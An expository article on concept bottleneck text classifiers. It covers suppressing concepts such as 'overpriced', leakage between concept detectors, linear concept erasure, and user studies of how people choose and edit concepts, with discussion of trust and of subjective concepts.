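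Suppose that 30 per cent of negative reviews and 10 per cent of positive ones complain about price. The true concept then carries 0.05 bits of information about the label. A detector that fires on 40 per cent of negative reviews and 1 per cent of positive ones carries 0.21 bits, so its CTL is the difference, 0.16. CTL compares only the amounts of information, so a detector that fired on rude waiters instead of prices would have a CTL of zero if rude waiters also appeared in 30 per cent of negative reviews and 10 per cent of positive ones. A user would need true labels for the concept to notice that mistake.

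Severe leakage does not always show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of concept-based models in which both models had almost the same concept accuracy and almost the same class accuracy. They then replaced every activation with the concept's true value. The last column below shows how much lower the resulting class accuracy was than that of a final layer trained on true values from the start.

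| Artificial dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | Loss with true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | Activations as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| TabularToy | Activations as unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| dSprites | Stronger training on concepts | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| dSprites | Weaker training on concepts | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
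| 3dshapes | Stronger training on concepts | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3dshapes | Weaker training on concepts | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

A concept can be predicted correctly on every example and still leak information about the class, because accuracy depends only on which side of a threshold the activation falls. Activations of 0.7 and 0.9 both mean "present", but the final layer can use the difference between them to predict the class. In all three pairs of models, the two leakage scores together identified the leakier model.

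Parisini and colleagues show how this happens on a task with two concepts, where the label is 1 if at least one of them is present. When training put little weight on getting the concepts right, the activations for the first concept came to resemble the label more than the concept itself. A model cannot leak in this way if its two parts are trained separately and only zeros and ones pass between them. They also warn that corrections are an unreliable test for leakage, because although a model has leaked if its accuracy falls when someone supplies true values, a model that responds well to corrections may have leaked too. The study used only tables and images, so it doesn't estimate how much text classifiers leak.

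The effect of suppressing a concept depends on which activation holds the leaked information. If the "rude staff" activation contains information about prices, that information remains when the user suppresses "overpriced". If the "overpriced" activation contains information about rude staff, suppressing it removes that information too, which is more than the user asked for.

### What the label-based correction teaches the detectors

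CB-LLM's training method gives a reason to expect leakage in both directions, because its label-based correction sets a negative concept's training score to zero on every positive review. The table applies this rule to four invented reviews, with invented similarities to the word "overpriced".

| Review | Similarity | Label | Training score for "overpriced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold soup and slow service, no mention of price | 0.10 | negative | 0.10 |
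| Wonderful soup and quick service, no mention of price | 0.10 | positive | 0 |
| Outrageous bill, nothing else | 0.40 | negative | 0.40 |
| Superb meal, outrageous bill | 0.40 | positive | 0 |

Neither the first review nor the second mentions prices, so to match the training scores, the detector for "overpriced" has to distinguish them by what the customer thought of the soup. It also has to stay inactive on the fourth review, even though that review contains exactly the complaint the detector is named after. When the network cannot determine a review's label, the detector's best activation is an intermediate value, which is higher the more negative the review seems overall.

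The same holds for every other concept on the negative list. If a customer gives one star only because of the price, her review still trains the "rude staff" detector to respond if the review has a positive similarity to that name. Her complaint about the price can then raise the scores of concepts unrelated to money, because those higher scores help the network recognise a negative review. Suppressing "overpriced" would remove some of the classifier's general negative signal but leave some of the signal caused by prices in other detectors.

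Sun and colleagues did not test this inference from the recipe, but some of their printed examples fit it. In the 2024 version of the classifier, the complaint about the $32 haircut counted more toward "rude staff" than toward "overpriced". A sample question from their survey of crowd workers describes a spa that shortened one massage, cancelled a second and kept the customer's $60. The explanation that appears to come from the classifier includes "unattractive store layout" and "inaccurate medical bills", which the customer doesn't mention. Odd concepts also appear in the explanations of positive predictions. The five main reasons for a positive prediction about a sushi restaurant include "great warranty and support", and the five for a circus show include "engaging podcasts".

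The five reviews that most strongly activate "unattractive store layout" are about disappointing shops and malls. Only one uses the word "layout". Most complain about a poor selection or a lack of bargains, and one calls the store large and beautiful. By contrast, the five reviews that most strongly activate "good breakfast options" are all about breakfast. The detectors have evidently learned something about each concept's subject, so they do more than repeat the label.

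Crowd workers also found that the detectors matched their names reasonably well. Sun and colleagues showed them the reviews with the highest activations for a concept and asked whether its name described most of them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Yelp concepts averaged 4.33, compared with 2.67 for a model whose concept labels came from the language model Llama 3. Workers may be generous, though, since randomly chosen Yelp reviews averaged 3.20 and 3.53 in two rounds of the 2024 survey. Highly activated reviews are also the wrong place to look for this kind of leakage, because the cold-soup review would never appear among the top five for "overpriced", yet a contribution of a few tenths from that concept can still decide the review's class when the margin is small.

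The accuracy figures support the same conclusion but don't prove it. The correction raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1 to 98.1 per cent. Part of that gain may be legitimate, since the rule also fixes real errors. The comparison model, which never used star ratings to label its concepts, reached 95.3 per cent even though Sun and colleagues labelled only 1,000 reviews for it. A model without the correction might therefore lose less accuracy than the drop to 93.1 suggests.

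Inserting the same complaint into different reviews would test the inference directly. One could take 200 glowing and 200 scathing reviews that do not mention price, add "The bill was outrageous" to each, and record how much the activation of "overpriced" rises. If the detector responds only to price, its activation should rise by similar amounts in both groups. A much smaller rise in the glowing reviews would mean that the detector has also learned the label. One could also check whether the activation of "rude staff" rises, which it should not.

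A second check, which needs no new sentences, would compare the "overpriced" activation in positive and negative reviews of the same kind of business, using only reviews that human readers have marked as saying nothing about price. A clear gap would mean that the detector responds to general displeasure. Repeating both checks on the version trained without the correction would show whether the correction is responsible, because some leakage could also come from RoBERTa or the embedding model.

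### Erasing a concept from the representation

All of CB-LLM's detectors compute their activations from the same 768 numbers that RoBERTa produces for a review. Unlike concept erasure, suppression doesn't change those numbers.

The two best-known methods of erasure are linear. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), from 2020, trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept. It then removes the direction that the probe uses. If w is the probe's list of weights and x the representation,

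x′ = x − [(w · x) ÷ (w · w)] w

The method trains a new probe on x′ and repeats both steps until new probes do little better than guessing. LEACE, from 2023, needs only one calculation. It makes the covariance between the representation and the concept exactly zero while changing the representation as little as possible on average. Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise together. For a concept that is either present or absent, zero covariance means that texts with and without the concept have the same average representation.

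Suppose a representation has only two numbers. Two reviews that complain about price are at (1, 3) and (1, −3), and two that do not are at (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The two groups average (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so only the first number covaries with the complaint. Setting it to zero leaves (0, 3) and (0, −3) for the complaints and (0, 1) and (0, −1) for the rest. Both groups now average (0, 0).

A linear predictor turns each representation into a score. Because the two groups' average representations are equal, their average scores are equal too. With a convex loss, such as the usual logistic loss, replacing every score in a group with that average cannot increase the group's average loss. Every review then has the same score, so no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than always giving the best constant score. This guarantee covers loss but not accuracy, and the rule "complaint if the second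 number is above 2" still gets three of the four reviews right.

A nonlinear predictor can recover the concept completely in this example, because the square of the second number is 9 for both complaints and 1 for both other reviews. CB-LLM can also recover it, because setting negative activations to zero is a nonlinear step. If one detector's activation is the second number and another's is its negative, the two activations after zeroing add up to 3 for each complaint and 1 for each other review, so a linear final layer can separate the groups perfectly. Erasing price from RoBERTa's output would therefore not guarantee that price stops affecting CB-LLM's predictions, even if every detector were linear before the zeroing step.

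Suppression gives the narrower guarantee that the "overpriced" activation no longer contributes to the prediction, whatever it contained. Any class of predictors that could recover price from the representation or from the other 247 activations can still do so.

Erasure can also damage concepts that the user wants to keep. Suppose two numbers represent each review, the first for price complaints and the second for rude service. Reviews with a price complaint average (2, 1), because rude service often accompanies it, and the others average (0, 0). Projecting out the direction (2, 1) makes the two averages equal. But it also moves a review at (0, 2), which mentions a rude waiter and doesn't complain about price, to (−0.8, 1.6). The review loses a fifth of its signal for rude service and gains a false signal about price.

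Kumar and colleagues objected to probe-based removal in 2022 because a probe trained to detect one concept may also use features that merely accompany it. Removing the probe's direction then damages those features and can leave part of the concept behind. LEACE solves only part of this problem. It avoids a series of separately trained probes and keeps the total change small, but it cannot remove a concept without affecting others correlated with it. If rude service and price complaints tend to occur together, a linear predictor can use any accurate representation of rude service to guess price complaints better than chance, so linear erasure has to distort the information about rude service to hide price complaints.

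A user who wants a classifier to ignore prices probably does not need an edit as strict as erasure, because she still wants complaints about rude waiters to count in full, even though they correlate with high prices. Erasure suits someone who must prevent later predictors from recovering a concept at all, such as a company that wants to keep an applicant's gender out of a shared representation.

Sun and colleagues use a related idea in a second model, which generates text. A short list of concepts cannot cover everything needed to choose the next word, so the model also has unnamed activations. Because these could make the named activations irrelevant, Sun and colleagues train a linear classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed activations, while training those activations to make the classifier's predictions uniform.

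To measure the benefit, they set one named concept to a high value and the others to zero, then check whether the generated text belongs to the intended class. With this extra training, the text belonged to the intended class 95 per cent of the time for positive and negative Yelp reviews, compared with 69 per cent without it. For the 14 classes of DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, the rates were 76 per cent with the training and 21 per cent without it. The named concepts had much less control when the same information could also reach the output through unnamed activations. Because the test adds a concept to generated text and the adversary was linear, the results do not show that a user could remove every trace of a concept.

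### Whether leakage is a fault

Espinosa Zarlenga disagrees with most researchers on concept-based models, who treat leakage as a defect to eliminate. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that a model restricted to an incomplete list loses information it needs to be accurate. For example, the classifier could not have recognised the complaint about cold soup in the invented Review C if its readings of the four concepts had contained no leakage.

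He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires that the extra part of the representation contain all the information about the label that the text provides and the concepts do not. With Y for the label, X for the text, C for the true concepts and R for that extra part,

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

The bar means "given that C is already known". The second condition, localisation, requires that whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label be in the part of the representation that users change when they edit that concept. In a review classifier with unnamed activations, those activations could contain information about cold soup, but information about prices would have to be in the "overpriced" concept.

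To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the endpoint loss to the training objective. This is the classifier's average loss on the task after someone has replaced every concept with its true value. He proves that, under idealised assumptions, minimising this loss is equivalent to achieving sufficiency. He has no such proof for localisation, but suggests that it follows because neural networks tend to learn the simpler of two solutions.

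His main experiment uses photographs of birds and only 22 named concepts. One model adds 500 unnamed activations and trains with the endpoint loss. It classifies 73.3 per cent of the photographs correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model whose two parts are trained separately to limit leakage. The two models detect the named concepts about equally well. Their final layers are also similar. On average, they share 4.31 of the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species, while two copies of the separately trained model with different random starts share 4.45. Without the endpoint loss, the overlap falls to 2.01.

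These figures are more reassuring for a user who wants to correct a concept than for one who wants to suppress it. The five largest weights show little about the other activations, and 500 small contributions can add up. If some of those other activations contain information about wing colour, suppressing "black wings" does not affect them, and a user can't look them up because they have no names.

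Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges that benign leakage alone cannot make a model respond well to corrections, since that also depends on how the final layer uses the representation. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, follows up on this gap. It proves that correcting a concept can increase the average task loss by an arbitrarily large amount compared with making no correction, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

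Correcting a concept's value can make a prediction worse. Suppose that price alone determines the label and that the detector for "overpriced" is wrong on 10 reviews in 100. An unnamed activation records when the detector is wrong, and the final predictor reverses the detector's answer in exactly those cases, so every prediction is correct. If a user then corrects the detector's ten wrong answers, the unnamed activation still signals an error, and the predictor reverses the corrected answers and gets all ten reviews wrong. This happens even though no information is missing or misplaced, because the predictor was trained to compensate for the detector's mistakes.

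Verghese and colleagues also object that the endpoint loss covers only the state in which a user has corrected every concept, which users rarely do when a model has hundreds. The paper therefore distinguishes harm at the endpoint from partial harm, which occurs after only some of the corrections. In simulations with five named concepts, the researchers tried all 32 combinations of corrections and all 120 orders of making them. When the model had no special training, 84 per cent of the orders passed through a harmful state. Harm at the endpoint and the share of harmful orders both increased as the unnamed concepts became more important to the task.

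Their remedy is a second term, the monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse. If ℓ(S) is the task loss after someone has corrected the set of concepts S, and i is the next concept to correct,

monotonic loss = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S))

The average covers training examples and randomly chosen sets and next concepts. The penalty is zero when the correction helps or makes no difference. Verghese and colleagues let the penalty change only the unnamed activations and the final predictor. They exclude the concept detectors because a network could otherwise reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

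They then trained bird classifiers on 80 different lists of 50 concepts and tried 512 random orders of correction on each.

| Training on bird photographs | Average harm at the endpoint | Average maximum partial harm | Orders with a harmful state | Accuracy without corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special loss | 0.0198 | not stated in the main text | not stated in the main text | 77.94% |
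| Endpoint loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.21% |
| Endpoint and monotonic loss | not stated in the main text | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.11% |

With the endpoint loss alone, complete correction helped on average, but nine in ten correction orders included a point where the user would have done better to change nothing. The monotonic loss reduced that share to about half and the size of the worst harm by 93 per cent, so much of the remaining harm was very small. Any increase in loss counts as a harmful state here, even one of 0.0054, which need not change any predicted species.

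Neither paper shows that users should avoid leaky models altogether. Espinosa Zarlenga's model was far more accurate than the strict alternative, and a method tested in the later experiments made corrections safer with almost no loss of accuracy. But the later results cast doubt on judging a model's leakage from its representation alone, or from its behaviour once every concept is correct.

Both papers bear on suppression only indirectly, because they study correcting concepts to their true values and compare predictions with the original labels. Suppression marks a complaint as absent even though the review contains it, and the user expects some predictions to move away from the original labels. An increase in loss therefore indicates harm in the bird experiments, but it may be the intended result when a user suppresses the price complaint in a review by a customer who loved her dinner and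 gave two stars because of the bill.

One of Verghese and colleagues' explanations does apply here. Changing one concept while leaving related ones alone can produce a combination that was rare in training, such as "overpriced" at zero while "hidden fees" and "excessive fees" are high. Because CB-LLM's final layer is linear, zeroing a concept still only subtracts that concept's contribution. A nonlinear predictor could respond to the unusual combination in ways that can't be read from any single weight. Training it on examples with randomly suppressed concepts might help, but the labels would have to exclude the suppressed concept's effect. Training on the original star ratings would reward the classifier for inferring the price complaint from the remaining concepts.

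## Studies of people who choose which concepts to remove

Sun and colleagues chose the concept "overpriced" themselves, and Marks and colleagues inspected the features of a classifier they had deliberately biased. An ordinary user has to choose from a list of concept names, perhaps with a few examples, and can't see which detectors leak information. Few studies have tested how well people make this choice. Most of the recent ones let people edit one case at a time, so their results apply only partly to suppressing a concept.

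### Crowd workers and word clouds

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) asked crowd workers to judge the internal features of small convolutional text classifiers, which detect telling phrases of two to four words. Each classifier had 30 unnamed features, so the researchers drew a word cloud for each feature, with the phrases that activated it most in the largest type. In the main experiments, ten workers judged each cloud, choosing the class it fitted or saying that it could be either. If the majority's answer differed from the class the feature's weights favoured, the program set those weights to zero for every text. This is the same edit as suppression, but the program then refitted the final layer on the original training data.

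In a first trial on Yelp reviews, the researchers ranked the features by how well the workers' answers matched the weights. Disabling the ten best-rated features clearly lowered macro-F1, while disabling the ten worst-rated ones raised it slightly. On Amazon product reviews, which the classifier sorted by product type, even the worst-rated features were somewhat useful. The method worked less well with another type of network, possibly because its word clouds did not accurately show what the features responded to.

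One of the main experiments concerned gender bias in a classifier that told surgeons' biographies from nurses'. Workers were firmly instructed not to count gender words as a sign of either job, and their votes disabled about 11 of the 30 features. A measure of the difference in false positive rates between the sexes fell from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negative rates fell from 0.338 to 0.149.

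Some bias remained because workers kept features that responded to phrases like "his surgical expertise", which concern surgery but also contain a gender word. One annotator then went through the word clouds again and disabled every feature with a gender word among its prominent phrases. Bias fell further, but macro-F1 also fell, from 0.950 to 0.933.

The same procedure increased gender bias in an abusive-language classifier, both on the dataset it was trained on and on a second one. The training data had led the classifier to treat harmless texts about women as abusive. Workers' votes disabled 12 of the 30 features, but many of those that remained again mixed gender with abuse, as in "these girls are terrible". Refitting the final layer may have given these mixed features more weight, though Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues did not test this. The annotator's stricter rule disabled 18 features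 and reduced most of the bias measures, but it lowered macro-F1 by 4 per cent on the first dataset and 1 per cent on the second.

The workers judged whether a cloud fitted a class, as they had been asked to, and a cloud about abusive remarks directed at women does fit "abusive". The annotator asked whether the cloud involved gender, which led to a different set of removals. A restaurant owner who wants price ignored would face the same choice over a concept such as "tiny portions for the money", which is about price but also relevant to whether a review is negative.

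A third experiment shows why accuracy on the original data can mislead users about their edits. A classifier trained to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism had learned to use the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. Workers disabled about 14 features. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts, where the names still helped, but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same two subjects.

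### Pruning concepts from an image classifier

Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran a user study on image classifiers with named concepts. After training, the objects in the images appeared alongside different things, so a concept that had helped the classifier in training could now mislead it. Participants looked at images and predictions and chose concepts to prune from the final layer. They had no data from the new setting, and nobody retrained the model.

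According to the summary in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), users' choices of which concepts to remove worked better than random pruning and only slightly worse than fine-tuning or greedy pruning. At each step, greedy pruning removes the concept whose removal improves accuracy most, so it needs labelled examples from the new setting. The users had no such examples, so coming close to greedy pruning is a good result.

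Random pruning is a weak baseline, however. If a class has one misleading concept and many useful ones, someone who recognises the misleading one half the time will easily beat random pruning. The benefit also depends on the classifier. When Enouen and Galhotra tried removal alone on the same type of classifier, with six people marking the concepts, accuracy on the worst-off group fell. People can evidently recognise a concept that should not affect a prediction without knowing how removing it will affect the classifier.

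### Doctors and Blackjack players

Furby and colleagues gave people a slider for each concept, which let them change its value for the current image and see the effect on the prediction. Because these were interventions, the changes did not carry over to the next image.

In the first of two studies, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in skin disease each diagnosed ten photographs as melanoma or as seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They also saw the model's diagnosis, which was based on 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and was correct for 70 per cent of the photographs. Participants could adjust the concepts with sliders, and seven of the 12 did so. Of their 93 changes, 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Participants who used the sliders were right 78.6 per cent of the time and those who did not 78.0 per cent, too small a difference to distinguish from chance in a study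 of this size.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played Blackjack with advice from a model that took images of the cards as input. Its concepts included the total of the player's hand and the dealer's first card. Some participants had a model that recommended the best move 98.9 per cent of the time, and others had one that did so 81.3 per cent of the time. With the better model, players who saw the concepts chose the best move 91.0 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for players who saw only the advice. With the worse model, the figures were 81.4 and 78.1 per cent.

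The evidence that changing the concepts helped is weaker. Of the 52 players who had sliders, 23 used them. Among players with the worse model and no other aids, those who used the sliders were right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for those who didn't. With the better model, those who used the sliders were right less often, at 83.8 per cent compared with 86.6 per cent. Across all groups, the difference was not statistically significant.

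Furby and colleagues also checked how the changes affected the model's output. People often made the concept values more accurate, but the model's recommendations mostly did not improve, except in the weaker Blackjack model. The researchers suggest that people and models weight the same concepts differently. Some of the changes were also experiments, in which a player moved a slider back and forth to see what would happen, and there is no reason to expect those to improve anything.

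### Emails and sparrows

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, object that the Blackjack study had only about 13 people per group and that sliders are confusing for facts that are either true or false. Their own two studies had 705 participants and used on-off boxes. In the first, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 classified photographs of sparrows as one of two species. Each classifier had six concepts, such as "time pressure" and "reply request" for emails and "striped chest" for birds.

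Each participant judged ten items. One group worked without the model's help, a second saw the model's label, a third also saw the detected concepts, and a fourth could switch concepts on or off for the current item and see whether the label changed. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten.

| | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without help | 76% | 73% |
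| With the model's label | 81% | 79% |
| With label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| With label and concepts that can be changed | 83% | 83% |
| Wrongly detected concepts that users changed | 22% | 33% |
| Correctly detected concepts that users changed | 9% | 5% |
| Correct answers on items where the user changed a concept | 82% | 88% |
| Correct answers on items where she changed none | 83% | 79% |
| Users who never changed a concept | 36% | 35% |

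On emails, people did better with any of the three kinds of help than alone, and no kind was significantly better than another. On birds, the label with concepts helped significantly, but the label alone did not. The comparison with working alone is less reliable for birds, because many more of the participants who worked alone failed the attention checks and were excluded from the analysis. The best groups scored 83 per cent, only three points more than the model would have scored without them.

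The concepts were most useful on emails the model got wrong. People who saw only the label were correct on about 55 per cent of those, and people who also saw the concepts on about 68 per cent. Letting people change the concepts did not measurably improve accuracy further on emails. For birds, participants who changed at least one concept during the study reached 86 per cent accuracy, significantly more than the label-only group. These participants chose to make changes, so they may have been more careful in general. Bogani and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because participants who chose to change concepts for emails showed no comparable improvement.

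The two rows about changed concepts come closest to showing whether users pick the right ones. Users were more than twice as likely to change a wrong email concept as a right one, which sounds encouraging. But right values usually outnumber wrong ones. If a share q of the values is wrong to begin with, the changes repair more values than they spoil only when

0.22 · q > 0.09 · (1 − q), that is, when q > 0.29

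For birds, the break-even point is 0.05 ÷ 0.38, or 13 per cent. Users who edit the concepts of a fairly accurate email classifier may therefore make its concept values less accurate. This is a harsh reading, since participants were also allowed to explore, and some of their "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. A language model supplied the concept labels for the emails, and when two of the researchers labelled the study's emails by hand, they agreed on only 74 per cent of the values, compared with 90 per cent for the birds. The email results are still probably more relevant to text concepts such as price complaints, which are more like "time pressure" than a bird's striped chest.

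### What editing does to trust

Furby and colleagues conclude that interventions raised trust, which they measure as agreement with the model. In Blackjack, players agreed with the model 86.7 per cent of the time when they had moved a slider and 77.1 per cent when they had not. But the 86.7 per cent includes matches with any recommendation the model gave while the player was moving sliders, which makes agreement easier. Agreement with the model's first recommendation was about 77 per cent in both cases.

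Doctors agreed with the model's first diagnosis on 65.6 per cent of the photographs where they moved a slider, against 81.8 per cent of those where they left the sliders alone. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions bring trust closer to the model's true accuracy of 70 per cent. Doctors could equally have moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the diagnosis.

In their studies, Bogani and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire of eight statements and found no overall difference between the groups that had a model. After they excluded participants who had never changed a concept, responses to one statement differed. People who had worked with the concepts agreed less that the system could outperform a novice, with median ratings out of 7 of 3.5 against 4 for emails and 4 against 5 for birds. This is weak evidence because only one of the eight statements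 differed, and only after the exclusion, although it was the same statement in both studies.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, studied how giving feedback affects people's impressions of a system that does not change. In their first experiment, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images in which a program had drawn boxes around human faces. Some only said whether the result was right, while others also deleted and drew boxes. The researchers told half of the participants that the program learned from their feedback between rounds, and used a 45-second pause to make this believable. The program's answers were actually fixed in advance, with 80 per cent correct in every round.

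Compared with the other participants, those who redrew the boxes thought the program had changed more for the worse. The paper's abstract also reports lower trust and lower perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment, though perceived accuracy came close. Telling participants that the program was learning made no difference. In every group, estimates of the program's accuracy fell between the first and last rounds.

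Two more experiments used text, the first with 144 crowd workers and the second with 94 computer science students. A classifier decided whether passages came from a history or a computer science textbook and listed the five words that most influenced its decision. One group gave no feedback, another corrected the label and rated the words, and the third also rewrote the list. Feedback had no effect on trust or perceived accuracy. All the groups thought the classifier was getting better, although it was right on 80 per cent of the passages throughout.

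Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, so each correction draws attention to a clear mistake, whereas choosing the five most telling words feels like teaching the system one's own view. They acknowledge that they did not vary subjectivity within one task, and that the text classifier's explanations included words while the face detector showed only boxes. This difference in explanations could be responsible for the contrast instead.

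Suppressing "overpriced" is closer to the second kind of feedback, because the user is stating a preference about what should count. These experiments give no reason to think that editing the classifier will make her trust it less. They do suggest that her feeling that it has improved is weak evidence, since people felt the same way about an unchanged classifier.

### Ratings of concept names

A user who picks concepts by name relies on the names being accurate. Crowd workers gave CB-LLM's Yelp concepts an average rating of 4.33 out of 5, but they saw only the reviews that activate each concept most strongly. Their ratings therefore don't show whether the names fit reviews with weaker activations, and even a weak activation can be enough to flip the prediction for a review near the decision boundary. FIND's word clouds similarly emphasize the strongest phrases, which take up most of the space.

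One could sort the 2,726 flipped reviews by activation, divide them into five equal bands and draw 40 from each. At the rate Sun and colleagues paid, having three workers judge whether each sampled review contains a real price complaint would cost only $30 before fees. If the share of real complaints dropped sharply in the lowest band, the user would know that many of her flips with low activation were accidents.

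### Suppressing a concept for every text

None of the three recent studies let people make a lasting change to a classifier. Participants who changed a sparrow's chest from plain to striped saw the effect only on that sparrow, whereas a user who suppresses a concept changes predictions for texts she may never open. FIND and the study by Yuksekgonul and colleagues did test lasting edits, but they measured accuracy and bias rather than whether participants foresaw which predictions would change. Furby and colleagues mention an earlier recommender system for text documents in which users edited concept values in their own profiles and accuracy rose by 20 to 47 per cent. Users of a recommender can judge an edit by whether they like the recommendations, but the owner of a review classifier would have to read the reviews whose predictions flipped.

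Results from on-off boxes may also not carry over to suppression because the two edits can change the class score by different amounts. In Bogani and colleagues' classifiers, activations run from −1 to 1, and the absence of a concept counts as evidence. Switching off a detected concept sets its activation to −1, while suppression would set it to 0. If a concept has a weight of 2 and an activation of 0.5, suppressing it lowers the class score by 1.0, while switching it off lowers the score by 3.0. People who practise with the boxes would expect larger effects than suppression produces.

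Suppressing a concept in such a classifier can even have the opposite of the intended effect. "Attachment interaction" counts towards "fraudulent", but its detector found only 7 per cent of the test emails that had it and fired on about seven emails in a thousand. On nearly all the rest, its activation was negative, which counted towards "legitimate". A user who set it to zero everywhere to stop attachments counting as a sign of fraud would therefore move almost every email's score towards "fraudulent", and she could not predict this from the concept's name.

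CB-LLM has 248 concepts for Yelp, while participants in these studies dealt with 6 concepts, 22 concepts or 30 word clouds. Furby and colleagues cite research in which people preferred to see no more than 32. Someone who wants the classifier to ignore price has to find "hidden fees" and "great value for the price" among the 248, and no study has measured how many of the related concepts people find.

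The participants also did not decide for themselves what the classifier should ignore. The researchers told them that gender should not count, or paid them a bonus for matching the original labels, so there was a right answer before anyone made an edit. A study of suppression would ask people to write down what they want ignored, let them choose the concepts, and have others label a sample of the flipped texts under each person's rule. Some participants should receive a sham edit that changes no predictions. If they were as satisfied as the rest, satisfaction would not be a valid measure of whether an edit worked.

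## Concepts that people disagree on or that change meaning with context

Even a user who finds every price concept on the list can only switch each one on or off for all texts at once. This works badly for concepts that people judge differently or whose meaning or relevance depends on the text.

People disagree about what counts as "overpriced". Suppose two customers pay $24 for the same burger. One writes, "Pricey, but that's downtown for you", and the other writes, "Twenty-four dollars for a burger is robbery." Suppressing "overpriced" stops the second complaint from counting. This helps restaurants whose customers object easily to prices, but it harms review readers on a tight budget, who may judge prices much as the second customer does.

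A word's meaning can also change with context. Members of a group sometimes reclaim a slur, using it among themselves with pride or affection. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect this in 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English. In one Italian post, a disabled writer applies a homophobic slur to herself while discussing Pride month. In another, the writer uses a similar slur to attack gay couples who have children by surrogacy.

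If a moderation classifier removes posts partly because of a concept called "homophobic slur", suppressing the concept may restore both reclaimed and hostile uses of the slur. Gay people would then be freer to use the word but less protected from people who use it against them. In the English data, annotators judged by majority that 147 posts reclaimed the slur and 1,564 did not. If a classifier had removed all of these because of the slur alone, suppression would restore more than ten other posts for every reclaimed one. Not all of the others are attacks. The ratio could also be quite different on ordinary social media, because the organisers favoured posts that also contained words like "pride".

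A concept can also be a fair reason for a negative label in one case but not in another. Customers may call a restaurant "overpriced" because its menu prices are high, which may only reflect the rent in an expensive city, or because it chose to add a service charge that first appears on the bill. Suppressing the concept discards both complaints, so it protects the restaurant that hides its charges as well as the one with high rent, and future customers lose a warning they would have wanted.

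### Whether removing a subjective concept makes predictions fairer

Sun and colleagues expect suppression to make predictions fairer, in this case because what counts as overpriced depends on the person and the location. To see how the edit handles location, suppose two cities have 1,000 reviews each, and a complaint about price is always enough to make a review negative.

| Negative reviews due to price | Expensive city | Cheap city |
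|---|---|---|
| Complaints about ordinary local prices | 150 | 20 |
| Complaints about undisclosed charges | 50 | 40 |
| Total before the edit | 200 | 60 |
| Total after suppressing "overpriced" | 0 | 0 |
| Total if only undisclosed charges count | 50 | 40 |

Before the edit, the classifier labels 20 per cent of reviews negative because of price in the expensive city and 6 per cent in the cheap one. Suppressing the price concept closes this gap completely but discards 90 complaints about undisclosed charges. So equal rates are a weak test of fairness. Even a classifier that labeled every review positive would pass it. Counting only undisclosed charges as negative removes nearly all of the gap and keeps the 90 complaints.

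Nobody has sorted the flipped Yelp reviews in this way, so the number of legitimate complaints that the edit discarded is unknown.

Subjectivity alone is a poor reason to remove a concept such as "overpriced" from a review classifier. Whether flavours are amazing or staff are rude is subjective too, and a classifier without subjective concepts would have little left to use. Customers' standards for price also vary by location, which is a stronger objection, but it justifies adjusting for location rather than ignoring price everywhere.

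The person who makes the edit also chooses for everyone who uses or is affected by the labels. A manager who never worries about a restaurant bill may decide that price is too subjective to count, and readers who do will see positive labels on places they can't afford.

There is still a good case for the edit. Leaving the concept on is also a choice, since the classifier learned its weight from the star ratings of whoever wrote the training reviews. An ordinary neural network might give price just as much influence without anyone knowing. With suppression, an operator can publish the list of disabled concepts, and a restaurant owner or customer can ask which reviews flipped and argue that some should not have. If the objection is convincing, the operator can restore the old weights, which brings back every old prediction.

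These advantages depend on the operator publishing the setting, because a reader who sees only the labels can't dispute the setting. The published list can also mislead her if other concepts still depend on price. Being able to challenge decisions makes unfair ones easier to correct, but it doesn't make the decisions fair.

### How far people agree

Researchers often measure agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha:

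α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers usually consider 0.8 high, and the alpha for judgements about offensive language is rarely close to that.

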